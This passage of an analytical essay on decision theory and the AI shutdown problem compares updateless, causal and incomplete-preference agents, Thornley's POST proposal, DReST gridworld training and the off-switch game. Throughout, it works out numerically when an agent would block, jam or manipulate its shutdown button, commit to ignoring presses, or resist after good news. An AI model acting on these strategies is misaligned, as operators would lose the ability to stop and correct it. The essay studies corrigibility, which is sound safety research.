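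*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the same reversal in a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before it is copied, the agent will modify itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it has not done so by the time it is copied, it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own and leaves itself unchanged. Its preferences are the same at both times, but after the copying it can no longer change the copy by changing itself. A CDT agent that rewrites its own decision procedure will therefore do well only in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite.

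A case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail shows how this could hurt an agent whose code other people hold. A researcher obtains the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has the code, but before the decision about the virus, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it can never pay. An agent that would take this chance does best, because the researcher could predict this from the code and would not release the virus.

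A CDT agent declines the modification because nothing it does now can causally affect what the researcher infers from the old code. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would even pay $49 million to avoid it. As in the twins' dilemma, choosing a whole policy would not help unless the agent also took into account the logical connection between its choice and the researcher's model of it.

Developers are in much the same position as this researcher, since they too have the original code. If a CDT agent first considers binding itself after its developers have saved and studied a copy, it is too late to affect the prediction they made from that copy. An updateless agent that recognises logical dependence doesn't need to bind itself before the copy is made.

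The developers could remove most of this difference by letting the agent bind itself and checking that the binding works before they decide whether to deploy it. They would repeat this before each new deployment. They could also install a binding mechanism themselves. An updateless agent has the advantage when the developers have already made their prediction or when no binding mechanism would hold.

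### Whether it is rational to carry out the plan

Philosophers have long argued about whether an agent in this position should go through with its plan. Gregory Kavka posed the question in his toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin. Kavka thought you would probably fail to win the money, because you can't intend to do something that you know you will have no reason to do.

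In the deployment case, the developers' prediction takes the place of the scanner. By the time anyone presses the shutdown button, the agent has already secured the deployment that its obedience was meant to secure. If Kavka is right about intentions, an agent that decides afresh at each moment can't sincerely plan to obey, however much it wants the developers to deploy it.

David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to form such a plan and carry it out. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended a disposition to keep agreements with others who will keep them too. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly, and concluded that the disposition is rational if others can detect it well enough. The 0.59 threshold in the deployment example plays a similar role. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher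 Wolfgang Schwarz, notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* lists a 1994 paper by Gauthier among the forerunners of policy selection.

Gauthier's position in that 1994 paper is weaker than updatelessness. He held that an agent should stick to a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This makes no difference in the deployment example, because an agent that obeys a press gets 4 and would probably have got 0 without its plan to obey. If being stopped is instead worth −2 and p is 0.9, obeying is still the better policy, at 3.6 compared with 1, so an updateless agent would obey. An agent that followed Gauthier's test would drop its plan once the press came, because it would have done better never to have run. The developers would foresee this and keep it switched off.

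McClennen argues for resolute choice by comparing it with sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent that expects to abandon a good plan must either use resources to bind itself to the plan or settle for a worse one, while a resolute agent can carry out the good plan without binding itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that precommitment takes foresight and can use up resources, and that FDT agents get its benefits without precommitting. They also think that the correct decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT for future problems as soon as it can. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

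Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations "insane". He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and who is certain never to face such a situation again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, who can no longer choose to avoid it. Similarly, an agent facing a press can no longer choose whether the developers deploy it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

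MacAskill turns the same intuition into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. He illustrates it with a case called Bomb, in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure returned "left", she would almost certainly have put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks that no plausible theory could recommend this. By his principle, a deployed agent should also ignore a press, since it knows that obeying will give it 4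 and ignoring will give it 10.

Demski replied to MacAskill that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected value according to the agent's own prior. He added that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some way that agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent by how it does across that whole process. In Bomb, nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. The process is easier to accept in the deployment case, where developers examine agents and choose which ones to switch on. MacAskill could still insist that once the shutdown button is pressed, the agent knows this process is over.

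Much of the disagreement is about what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. He proposes global CDT, which uses CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. He says the same of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent that obeys a press would then be doing the wrong thing out of the right disposition, and the disposition is what its developers choose. Levinstein and Soares (2020) go further and argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an act can be optimal even if it is causally dominated, meaning roughly that another act would do better however things already stood. Obeying a press is dominated because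 the deployed agent gets more by ignoring it, whatever the developers predicted.

Engineers can use decision theory to design and train agents, as Thornley (2025) proposes, without settling this argument. The objections would matter in practice if the agent came to agree with them and changed how it chose. Whether trained models reason in any of these ways is a separate, empirical question.

MacAskill and Schwarz both consider which decision procedure an engineer should build into an AI. MacAskill expects the best one to be far messier than CDT or FDT and to depend on the agent's environment and computing resources. Schwarz points out that even an engineer who only wants the agent to do well shouldn't always choose FDT, since someone might set out to punish agents that use it. He prefers to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a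 blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it.

Schwarz's approach can make an agent obey the shutdown button without any prediction. If ignoring a press were worth 3 to the agent instead of 10, it would obey, because obeying is worth 4. But it would still prefer that the button not be pressed, and would give up 1 to jam it, as before. If obeying were worth 14, the agent would obey, but it would also give up 1 to raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. To remove the incentives both to prevent a press and to cause one, a designer would have to make obeying a press worth about as much to the agent as finishing its task, make ignoring a press worth less than either, and keep the first two values close as the agent's circumstances changed.

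## An agent with incomplete preferences

Making an agent value being stopped exactly as much as finishing its task is a fragile solution, because a slight improvement to either outcome makes the agent prefer that outcome. Incomplete preferences would remove the need for exact equality. An agent with such preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, even when one of the two is made slightly better or worse. Choosing a whole plan in advance changes what this agent does, even when nobody predicts its behaviour. Planning protects it from foolish trades but can also lead it to manipulate the shutdown button.

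### Why the wanted behaviour implies a gap

John Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* starts from the behaviour that operators want. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, with A2 better than A1 for the agent's task, and let B1 be an outcome in which somebody presses it. A useful agent will spend resources to turn A1 into A2, but if it is also safe, it will spend nothing to turn A1 or A2 into B1, or B1 into A1 or A2.

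If the agent ranked all three outcomes, its refusal to pay would mean that it valued B1 the same as A1 and the same as A2. It would then have to value A1 and A2 equally, so it would make no effort to get A2 instead of A1. No complete ranking fits the wanted behaviour, so the agent must have a gap between outcomes with a press and outcomes without one. The argument assumes that preferences are transitive, and its conclusion is much the same as that of Thornley's Second Theorem.

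People have gaps like this too. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes choosing at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. He still chooses at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although he would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

Wentworth says an agent lacks a preference between two options if it won't give up either to gain the other, while Thornley says it lacks one if it chooses between them at random. Operators need an agent that won't give anything up to influence which option it gets, but Thornley's training method produces one that chooses at random. His proposal therefore depends on the random choice being accompanied by the refusal, and he argues that it will be in any competent agent. For example, if a spinning wheel decides which ice cream a customer gets, and the customer has no favourite flavour, they won't bribe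 the seller to rig the wheel.

### How planning protects the agent

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that can leave the agent with something worse than it could have kept for free. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself, and would then lose its indifference to the shutdown button.

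In the single-souring money pump, the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A-, a slightly worse version of A. The agent prefers A to A- but ranks neither against B. A myopic agent considers each swap separately and has no preference against either, so it may end up with A-. A resolute agent compares three plans at the start: keep A, take B and keep it, or take B and swap it for A-. The third plan is worse than the first, so the agent adopts one of the other two and sticks to it. An updateless agent does the same, because its policy already specifies what to do if someone offers A- for B.

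Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice in this way. Thornley's argument requires only that training can produce an agent that sticks to its plan. If training can do this, money pumps give the agent no reason to complete its preferences.

Even so, the resolute agent reliably refuses to swap B for A-, just as it would if it preferred B. Trammelling is the process by which an agent with incomplete preferences comes to act as if it had filled the gaps in them. It is harmless here, but in other cases it involves the shutdown button.

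### How planning can lead to manipulation

Wentworth points out that an agent could commit itself to causing a press in some cases and preventing one in others. Let A+ and A- be a good and a poor outcome without a press, and let B be the outcome with one. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, it faces a 10 per cent chance of A+, a 40 per cent chance of A- and a 50 per cent chance of B. The agent can reach a better mixture by acting differently in different worlds, as in this invented breakdown:

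| Share of worlds | What operators would do | Outcome without a press | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not press | A+ | Leaves the button alone | A+ |
| 10% | Not press | A- | Leaves the button alone | A- |
| 30% | Not press | A- | Presses the button | B |
| 30% | Press | A+ | Blocks the button | A+ |
| 20% | Press | A- | Leaves the button alone | B |

The agent now has a 40 per cent chance of A+, a 10 per cent chance of A- and the same 50 per cent chance of B. It has improved the outcomes without a press and left the chance of a press unchanged, so its incomplete preferences favour the new policy. But in 60 per cent of worlds, the button ends up in the opposite state from the one the operators would have chosen. The operators wanted to decide when the agent stops, and keeping the overall chance of a press the same doesn't preserve that control.

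An agent that decided afresh in each world would have no reason to do any of this. Once it knew it was heading for A-, it would have no preference between A- and B, so it would use no resources to bring about a press. Only an agent that compares whole policies before it learns which world it is in would see the improvement. Wentworth's agent needs a way to precommit in order to benefit, while an updateless agent adopts the policy and carries it out. This is an inference from the definition of updatelessness, but it means that choosing a policy in advance can give an agent a motive for manipulation that it wouldn't otherwise have.

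### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete without being vulnerable to money pumps. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any plan it now finds acceptable that wasn't worse than some other plan at an earlier point. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B finds both B and A- acceptable. Since A- was worse than A at the start, the agent keeps B. The rule selects only among plans the agent currently finds acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its current preferences.

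Petersen doesn't require preferences to be transitive. He requires only that a chain of weak preferences never leads back to its starting point if it includes a strict preference. He then takes the main ways of planning in turn:

- If the agent knows what each choice leads to and makes a new plan at every step, it can reach all the outcomes that were among the best at the start, and no others.
- If there is uncertainty, an agent that makes a new plan at every step still never regrets an earlier plan, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
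- If the probability does depend on the agent's later plans, backward induction combined with Petersen's rule still works. Without the rule, backward induction can leave the agent with a worse outcome than it could have had.
- A resolute agent is invulnerable by construction, because it never carries out a plan that was inferior when it chose.

The condition on probabilities fails when developers deploy an agent only if they predict that it will obey. Petersen's result for backward induction covers a similar case, a sequential version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He also equates resolute choice with what writers on AI alignment informally call updatelessness. An updateless agent therefore doesn't need his rule, but an agent that follows the rule can avoid money pumps without being updateless.

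Whether the agent also avoids trammelling depends on what the word means. Petersen defines trammelling as repeated choices shrinking the set of plans that the agent's preferences permit. He argues that this never happens if the agent knows the structure of its choices. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to go either way when it set off.

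Some trammelling can occur if options appear that the agent had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit to it. He sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options if and only if they are in the same class. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose among at least as many options as there are classes. An agent with a gap between pressed and unpressed outcomes would thus keep at least one option of each kind open.

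Wentworth replied in the comments on Petersen's article that this moves all the trammelling to the first step. The agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the start, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan involves preventing anyone from pressing the button, it doesn't help the operators that the agent could have picked a different one.

Petersen answered that picking B from A, A+ and B doesn't reveal a preference for B, because the agent might pick A+ if it faced the same options again. He needs several plans to remain permitted because this keeps the agent from caring how probability is divided among them. He agreed that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and he relies on the rest of Thornley's proposal for that.

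Another commenter offered a case that tests the dispute. An agent can keep A or take B, and if it takes B, it can later swap it for A+. An agent that foresees the swap won't keep A, because it can have A+ instead. So it will reliably take B first, even though it has no preference between A and B. If B means that the button has been pressed, the agent might accept being inactive for a while so that it can return in a better position. Petersen correctly replied that the agent could still end with either A+ or B. But an updateless agent adopts only one plan, and operators have to deal with that plan, so Wentworth's description of its behaviour is more useful to them.

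### Timestep Dominance

Thornley replied to the worry about trammelling in a comment on Wentworth's post. He argued that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. A designer should therefore make the agent strictly prefer not to resist shutdown.

The condition he proposed is called Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected total utility for every possible time of shutdown, and more for at least one. The agent must then prefer it. Thornley's example has two options, and the numbers inside the brackets are the utility gained at each timestep:

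- Leave gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1.
- Block gives ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9.

Blocking the button reduces utility by 1 at the first timestep but makes a longer run much more likely. An agent that maximised expected total utility would choose Block, which has an expected utility of 1.8, over Leave, which has 1.2. But if shutdown comes at the second timestep, Leave gives 1 and Block gives 0. If it comes at the third, Leave gives 3 and Block gives 2. Leave therefore timestep-dominates Block, so an agent that satisfies the condition will leave the button alone.

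Thornley also argued that earlier choices won't gradually weaken this preference. They could do so only if the agent first faced a direct choice between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, and later faced a choice between Leave and Block. The agent would then have to assign a positive probability to trajectories it had previously given zero probability, which an agent that updates properly never does. This argument helps against trammelling that builds up over a series of choices, but not against a policy that the agent adopts at the start, when it has already considered every possibility.

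The main objection to Timestep Dominance is that resisting shutdown may not leave the agent worse off at any timestep. An agent working on a long-term plan might divert some computing power to seizing the shutdown button, with no effect on its results until long after the first possible shutdown. It might have spare capacity, or find that lying to its operators takes fewer resources than gathering true data for them. If the button needed maintenance, the agent could let it break.

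In the trade across worlds, whether Timestep Dominance requires the agent to manipulate the button depends on whether manipulation worsens the agent's prospects when there is a press. Suppose that A+ is worth 10, A- is worth 5 and B is worth 4, that every press comes at the same timestep, and that every run without a press ends at the same later one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it averages 6 when there is no press and 4 when there is one. If it manipulates the button, the first average rises to 9. If the second average stays at 4, Timestep Dominance requires the agent to manipulate the button. If manipulation lowers the second average to 3.9, each policy is better for one time of shutdown, and Timestep Dominance no longer decides between them.

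### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley currently proposes training agents that have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". These gaps in the agent's preferences are unusually robust, because no improvement to a short trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a long one.

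He then proves that an agent that has POST and meets some conditions he expects of any competent agent will never give anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. He calls this Neutrality, and it closely resembles Timestep Dominance. A neutral agent won't resist shutdown if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every trajectory length and better for one.

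Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always takes resources that an agent could put to better use. One exception is an agent that blocks its only shutdown button by building a paperclip factory on top of it, because that is the most convenient place to build. He recommends providing several independent ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. Developers could also make resistance worse for the agent, for example by training it to be partly averse to resisting or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist.

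Neutrality alone doesn't make the agent useful. Suppose it can earn its user 1 dollar now, or nothing now and 3 dollars at the next timestep if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of each option for each possible trajectory length, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. In this example, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

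Neutrality+ also settles the trade across worlds that Timestep Dominance left open, and it ranks manipulation higher. The manipulating policy scores 9 + 3.9 = 12.9, while leaving the button alone scores 6 + 4 = 10.

Thornley calls this weakness "managing the news", a term he takes from Soares and colleagues. In his example, an agent will soon see the result of a coin toss. Whatever the result, it earns 1 dollar at each of the first two timesteps. After the bad result, it will earn nothing at the third timestep and then shut down. After the good result, its operators will probably shut it down before the third timestep, but if they don't, it will earn another 3 dollars. If the agent doesn't interfere, the chances are 50 per cent for the bad result, 40 per cent for the good result with an early shutdown, and 10 per cent for the good result with the extra 3 dollars.

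Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss gives the good result. With the robot, the chance of an early shutdown falls to 10 per cent, and the chance of earning the 3 dollars rises to 40 per cent. The short trajectories are worth 2 either way, but the average value of the long ones rises from 2.5 to about 3.33, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

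Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice. If the robot costs 1 dollar at the first timestep, building it lowers the agent's total to about 3.33, compared with 4.5 for not interfering, so the agent doesn't build it. A neutral agent also chooses the cheapest way to bind itself, which will probably be obvious to its operators. If the agent can't bind itself, it won't resist after the good result, because resisting would then only make it worse off.

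That last defence assumes that the agent decides afresh when the news arrives. An updateless agent can adopt the policy "resist after the good result" at the start and follow it without a robot. Suppose that resisting costs c dollars at the second timestep, and changes the probabilities just as the robot did. The two policies score:

- Never resist: 2 + 2.5 = 4.5
- Resist after the good result: (2 − c) + (3.33 − 0.44c) = 5.33 − 1.44c

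The resisting policy scores higher if c is less than about 0.58, so an updateless agent will resist if the cost is low enough. An agent that decides afresh after the good result will allow shutdown at any positive cost. The operators also have no robot to notice beforehand. Thornley doesn't consider this version of the case, but he relies on resolute choice to protect his agents from money pumps, and an agent that was resolute about this plan would also resist.

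Petersen's rule suggests a way out, because it breaks ties in a way that protects an agent from the single-souring pump without making it choose against its current preferences. An agent that used the rule and made a new plan at every step would decline to resist when the good result came, abandoning a policy it had judged best at the start. Updatelessness is supposed to prevent this inconsistency over time, but here operators would be better off if the agent remained inconsistent.

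### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train agents to satisfy POST. Ordinary training often produces an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, so they used a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length.

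The agent runs through the same small environment many times, in what the researchers call mini-episodes, and a series of these makes up a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, an agent that collects a coin of value c receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length in the current meta-episode, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the short one twice, then in the third mini-episode DReST multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the short one again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the long one.

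The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them. The researchers prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and to collect as much as possible whichever length it chooses.

The environments were gridworlds, small grids of cells with walls and coins. In the main example, the coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a mini-episode ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end by another four. An ideal agent would step on the button half the time, and would collect the coin worth 2 in short mini-episodes and the coin worth 3 in long ones.

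Thornley and colleagues scored each agent on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the lengths it chooses. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time, about 0.47 for one that chooses the same length nine times in ten, and 0 for one that always does. An agent that always pressed the delay button and took the coin worth 3 could therefore have the maximum usefulness score and a neutrality score of 0.

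The researchers trained agents in this gridworld and eight others with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each DReST agent trained for 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes, or 131,072 mini-episodes in all. These agents learned to be useful and neutral. They didn't need many more mini-episodes than agents with a conventional reward to become good at collecting coins.

This is evidence that the reward function can make very simple agents choose randomly between trajectory lengths. But these agents chose between fixed trajectories, while an agent in the wider world would choose between lotteries in which shutdown might come at any time. Thornley and colleagues rely on the theoretical argument to infer from random choice in the gridworld that agents would allow shutdown outside it. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would refuse to give something up for a longer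 run, or what it would do if it could commit to a plan before receiving new information.

### What the agent gives up

Neutral agents can be reckless, because they ignore how their actions affect the chance of an early shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can add 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will add another 100. Shutdown is 99 per cent likely if it steals and 1 per cent likely if it works, so working brings in 100 dollars on average and stealing brings in 3. But stealing is a dollar better whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals.

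Thornley answers that operators can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law. They would need to get only POST right on the first attempt, and could then correct the agent's other preferences over several attempts. This is an advantage if operators can tolerate the early mistakes.

Thorstad complains that worry about catastrophic failures to shut down has led to technical solutions with a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance. He thinks researchers should establish how far agents would resist shutdown, and why, before deciding whether that loss is worth accepting. The gridworld results address only part of this complaint. They suggest that the extra training needed may be small, but they don't measure how much a deployed agent would lose by ignoring how its actions affect its own survival. In the example of the thief, the agent loses nearly all the value of its work.

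### Ranking compliant policies first

LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov has remarked that a single updateless decision need not maximize expected utility. Money-pump arguments show how an agent can lose out over a series of choices, but an updateless agent chooses only once, when it picks a policy, and it can use any ranking of policies to do so. A designer might therefore rank policies first by whether the agent shuts down when told to and never interferes with the button, and then by how useful they are.

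In theory, this works. The agent adopts the most useful compliant policy and follows it even when nobody is watching. It rejects both the trade across worlds and the plan to resist after good news, because both are in the lower group. It doesn't need incomplete preferences, and no later observation can change its choice of policy. But it obeys only because the designer ranked compliant policies above the others.

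The designer also has to say which policies are compliant. Thornley points out that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't. A reader of Wentworth's post asked about an AI whose task is to make money and which persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It is hard to say whether this AI is doing its job or bribing its owner to leave it on. The agent will look for the most useful policy that counts as compliant, so if the designer wrongly classifies a policy as compliant, the agent may well choose one that exploits the mistake.

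Compliance is also hard to define when outcomes are uncertain. If a policy counts as compliant because of the acts it prescribes, the agent may still disable the button by accident, as the builder of the paperclip factory did. If compliance instead means the probability that operators will be able to shut the agent down, no policy can guarantee it. An agent that put compliance first would then prefer a policy with a 99.999 per cent chance of successful shutdown and no useful work to one with a 99.998 per cent chance and a great deal of useful work. The designer could treat every policy above, say, 99.9 per cent as equally compliant, but the agent would then accept up to a 0.1 per cent chance that shutdown fails whenever doing so helped with the task.

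Thornley defends POST by arguing that simple conditions are easier to train than ones that depend on complicated human preferences. Choosing at random between trajectory lengths is a simple condition in this sense, while ranking every policy by whether people would regard it as compliant depends on those preferences.

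## An agent whose prior is wrong or too narrow

A designer could have the agent learn what its operators want and treat an instruction to stop as evidence about it, instead of defining compliance in advance. Such an agent obeys only if its prior makes the instruction informative enough. If it starts out too confident in its plans, it will take the instruction for a mistake and carry on. Choosing a policy in advance does not correct this, and it can make a bad prior more damaging, because the agent keeps giving weight to possibilities that it has since ruled out.

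### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much a certain action is worth to her. It can act immediately without her oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones.

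People make mistakes, however. In an invented version of the game, the action is worth either 10 or −20, and stopping is worth 0. The human is right 90 per cent of the time, so she presses the button in 90 per cent of the bad cases and 10 per cent of the good ones. If the agent's prior gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6, the two policies are worth:

- Obey a press: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6
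- Ignore a press: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the prior gives the good outcome 0.99, they are worth:

- Obey a press: 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.89
- Ignore a press: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7

The best policy switches from obeying the button to ignoring it when the prior probability of the good outcome exceeds 18/19, or about 0.947. An updateless agent with a prior of 0.99 therefore commits to ignoring the button.

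As before, a Bayesian agent that updates from the same prior acts the same way as one that chooses its policy in advance, because nothing here responds to the agent's policy. If it starts by giving the good outcome a probability of 0.99, it expects most presses to be mistakes. After a press, the probability is still about 0.92 and carrying on is worth 7.5 on average, so the agent carries on. If it starts from 0.6, a press lowers the probability to about 0.14. Carrying on would then lose 15.7 on average, so the agent stops.

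An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Suppose that a second operator has her own button and judges the action independently, with the same accuracy as the first. Each press divides the odds that the action is good by nine. Two presses reduce them from 99 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and at those odds continuing loses 3.5 on average. The updating agent stops after the second press. The updateless agent does too, because its best policy from the start was to ignore one press and obey two. Operators can therefore get an overconfident agent of either kind to stop if they have enough independent evidence. An agent that started with a probability of 0.9999 that the action is good would need four presses, and one that gave the bad outcome zero probability would not stop after any number of presses.

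Even an agent with a modest prior may want to block the button if it can learn the action's effects another way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem. In the example with a prior of 0.6, suppose the agent could block the button, study the action's effects without losing any value, and then decide. It would act only in the good cases, which is worth 6, while obeying the fallible human is worth 4.6, so both kinds of agent would block the button.

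### Why deference depends on the prior

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the off-switch game doesn't achieve what its designers hoped for. In an example adapted from Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks.

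Now suppose that her answer misleads Rob with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This drops below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then books without asking. A lower error rate would not remove the problem, because Neth can construct the same case for any rate above zero by making Rob more confident that Alice wants the hotel.

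Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deference to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the theorem, free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth replies that deferring to Alice requires Rob to obey her as well as learn from her. If her answers mislead 2 per cent of the time, Rob is willing to hear one but will book the hotel whatever she answers.

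Making the agent uncertain was partly meant to spare designers from having to specify the right goal. Neth points out that the agent's willingness to be switched off now depends on its prior over human preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify. If Rob's prior is reasonable, we might be glad that it sometimes overrules Alice. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal orders. But if Rob's prior is strange, the same reasoning could lead it to carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange, without asking anyone. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise observe that an inaccurate prior can make such an agent ignore the instructions meant to correct its important errors.

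*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the human errs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this analysis treats an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. They model her as someone who reasons well, but within limits, and prove that the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent that starts at 0.99 also represents its uncertainty and still ignores the button.

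Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's other tasks. The robot's obedience would then not depend on how confident it is in its plans, but this approach, like ranking compliant policies first, requires a definition of compliance.

Choosing a policy in advance does answer another of Neth's worries, that an agent might not want to learn about our preferences at all. An agent that pays special attention to worst cases, or has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, may turn down free information. An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly may do the same, and Neth thinks most real agents would have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general. But an agent that ranks whole policies can always choose one that disregards a given observation, so a free observation can't make the best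 available policy worse, provided that the agent trusts itself to follow the policy and nobody reacts to its being informed. Neth doesn't draw this conclusion, and it should do little to reassure operators, because an agent that is willing to hear an instruction may still ignore it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless agents and updating agents choose differently in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, she gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

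In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on the coin toss refuses to pay, because it sees that paying would only lose 100 dollars. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 4,950 dollars on average. Parfit's hitchhiker owes his life to being someone who pays, but an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return, because the whole benefit falls in a world that it knows never came about.

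A developer could use the same arrangement to get an agent to accept shutdown. In an invented example, the agent loses 10 if it is shut down. The developer tosses a coin and asks for the shutdown on tails. On heads, she gives the agent 100 if she predicts that it would have accepted on tails. If her predictions are perfect, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, an updating agent compares a loss of 10 with no loss and refuses. The updateless agent accepts, even if nobody is watching. Accepting is the better policy as long as the developer's predictions are right more than 55 per cent of the time.

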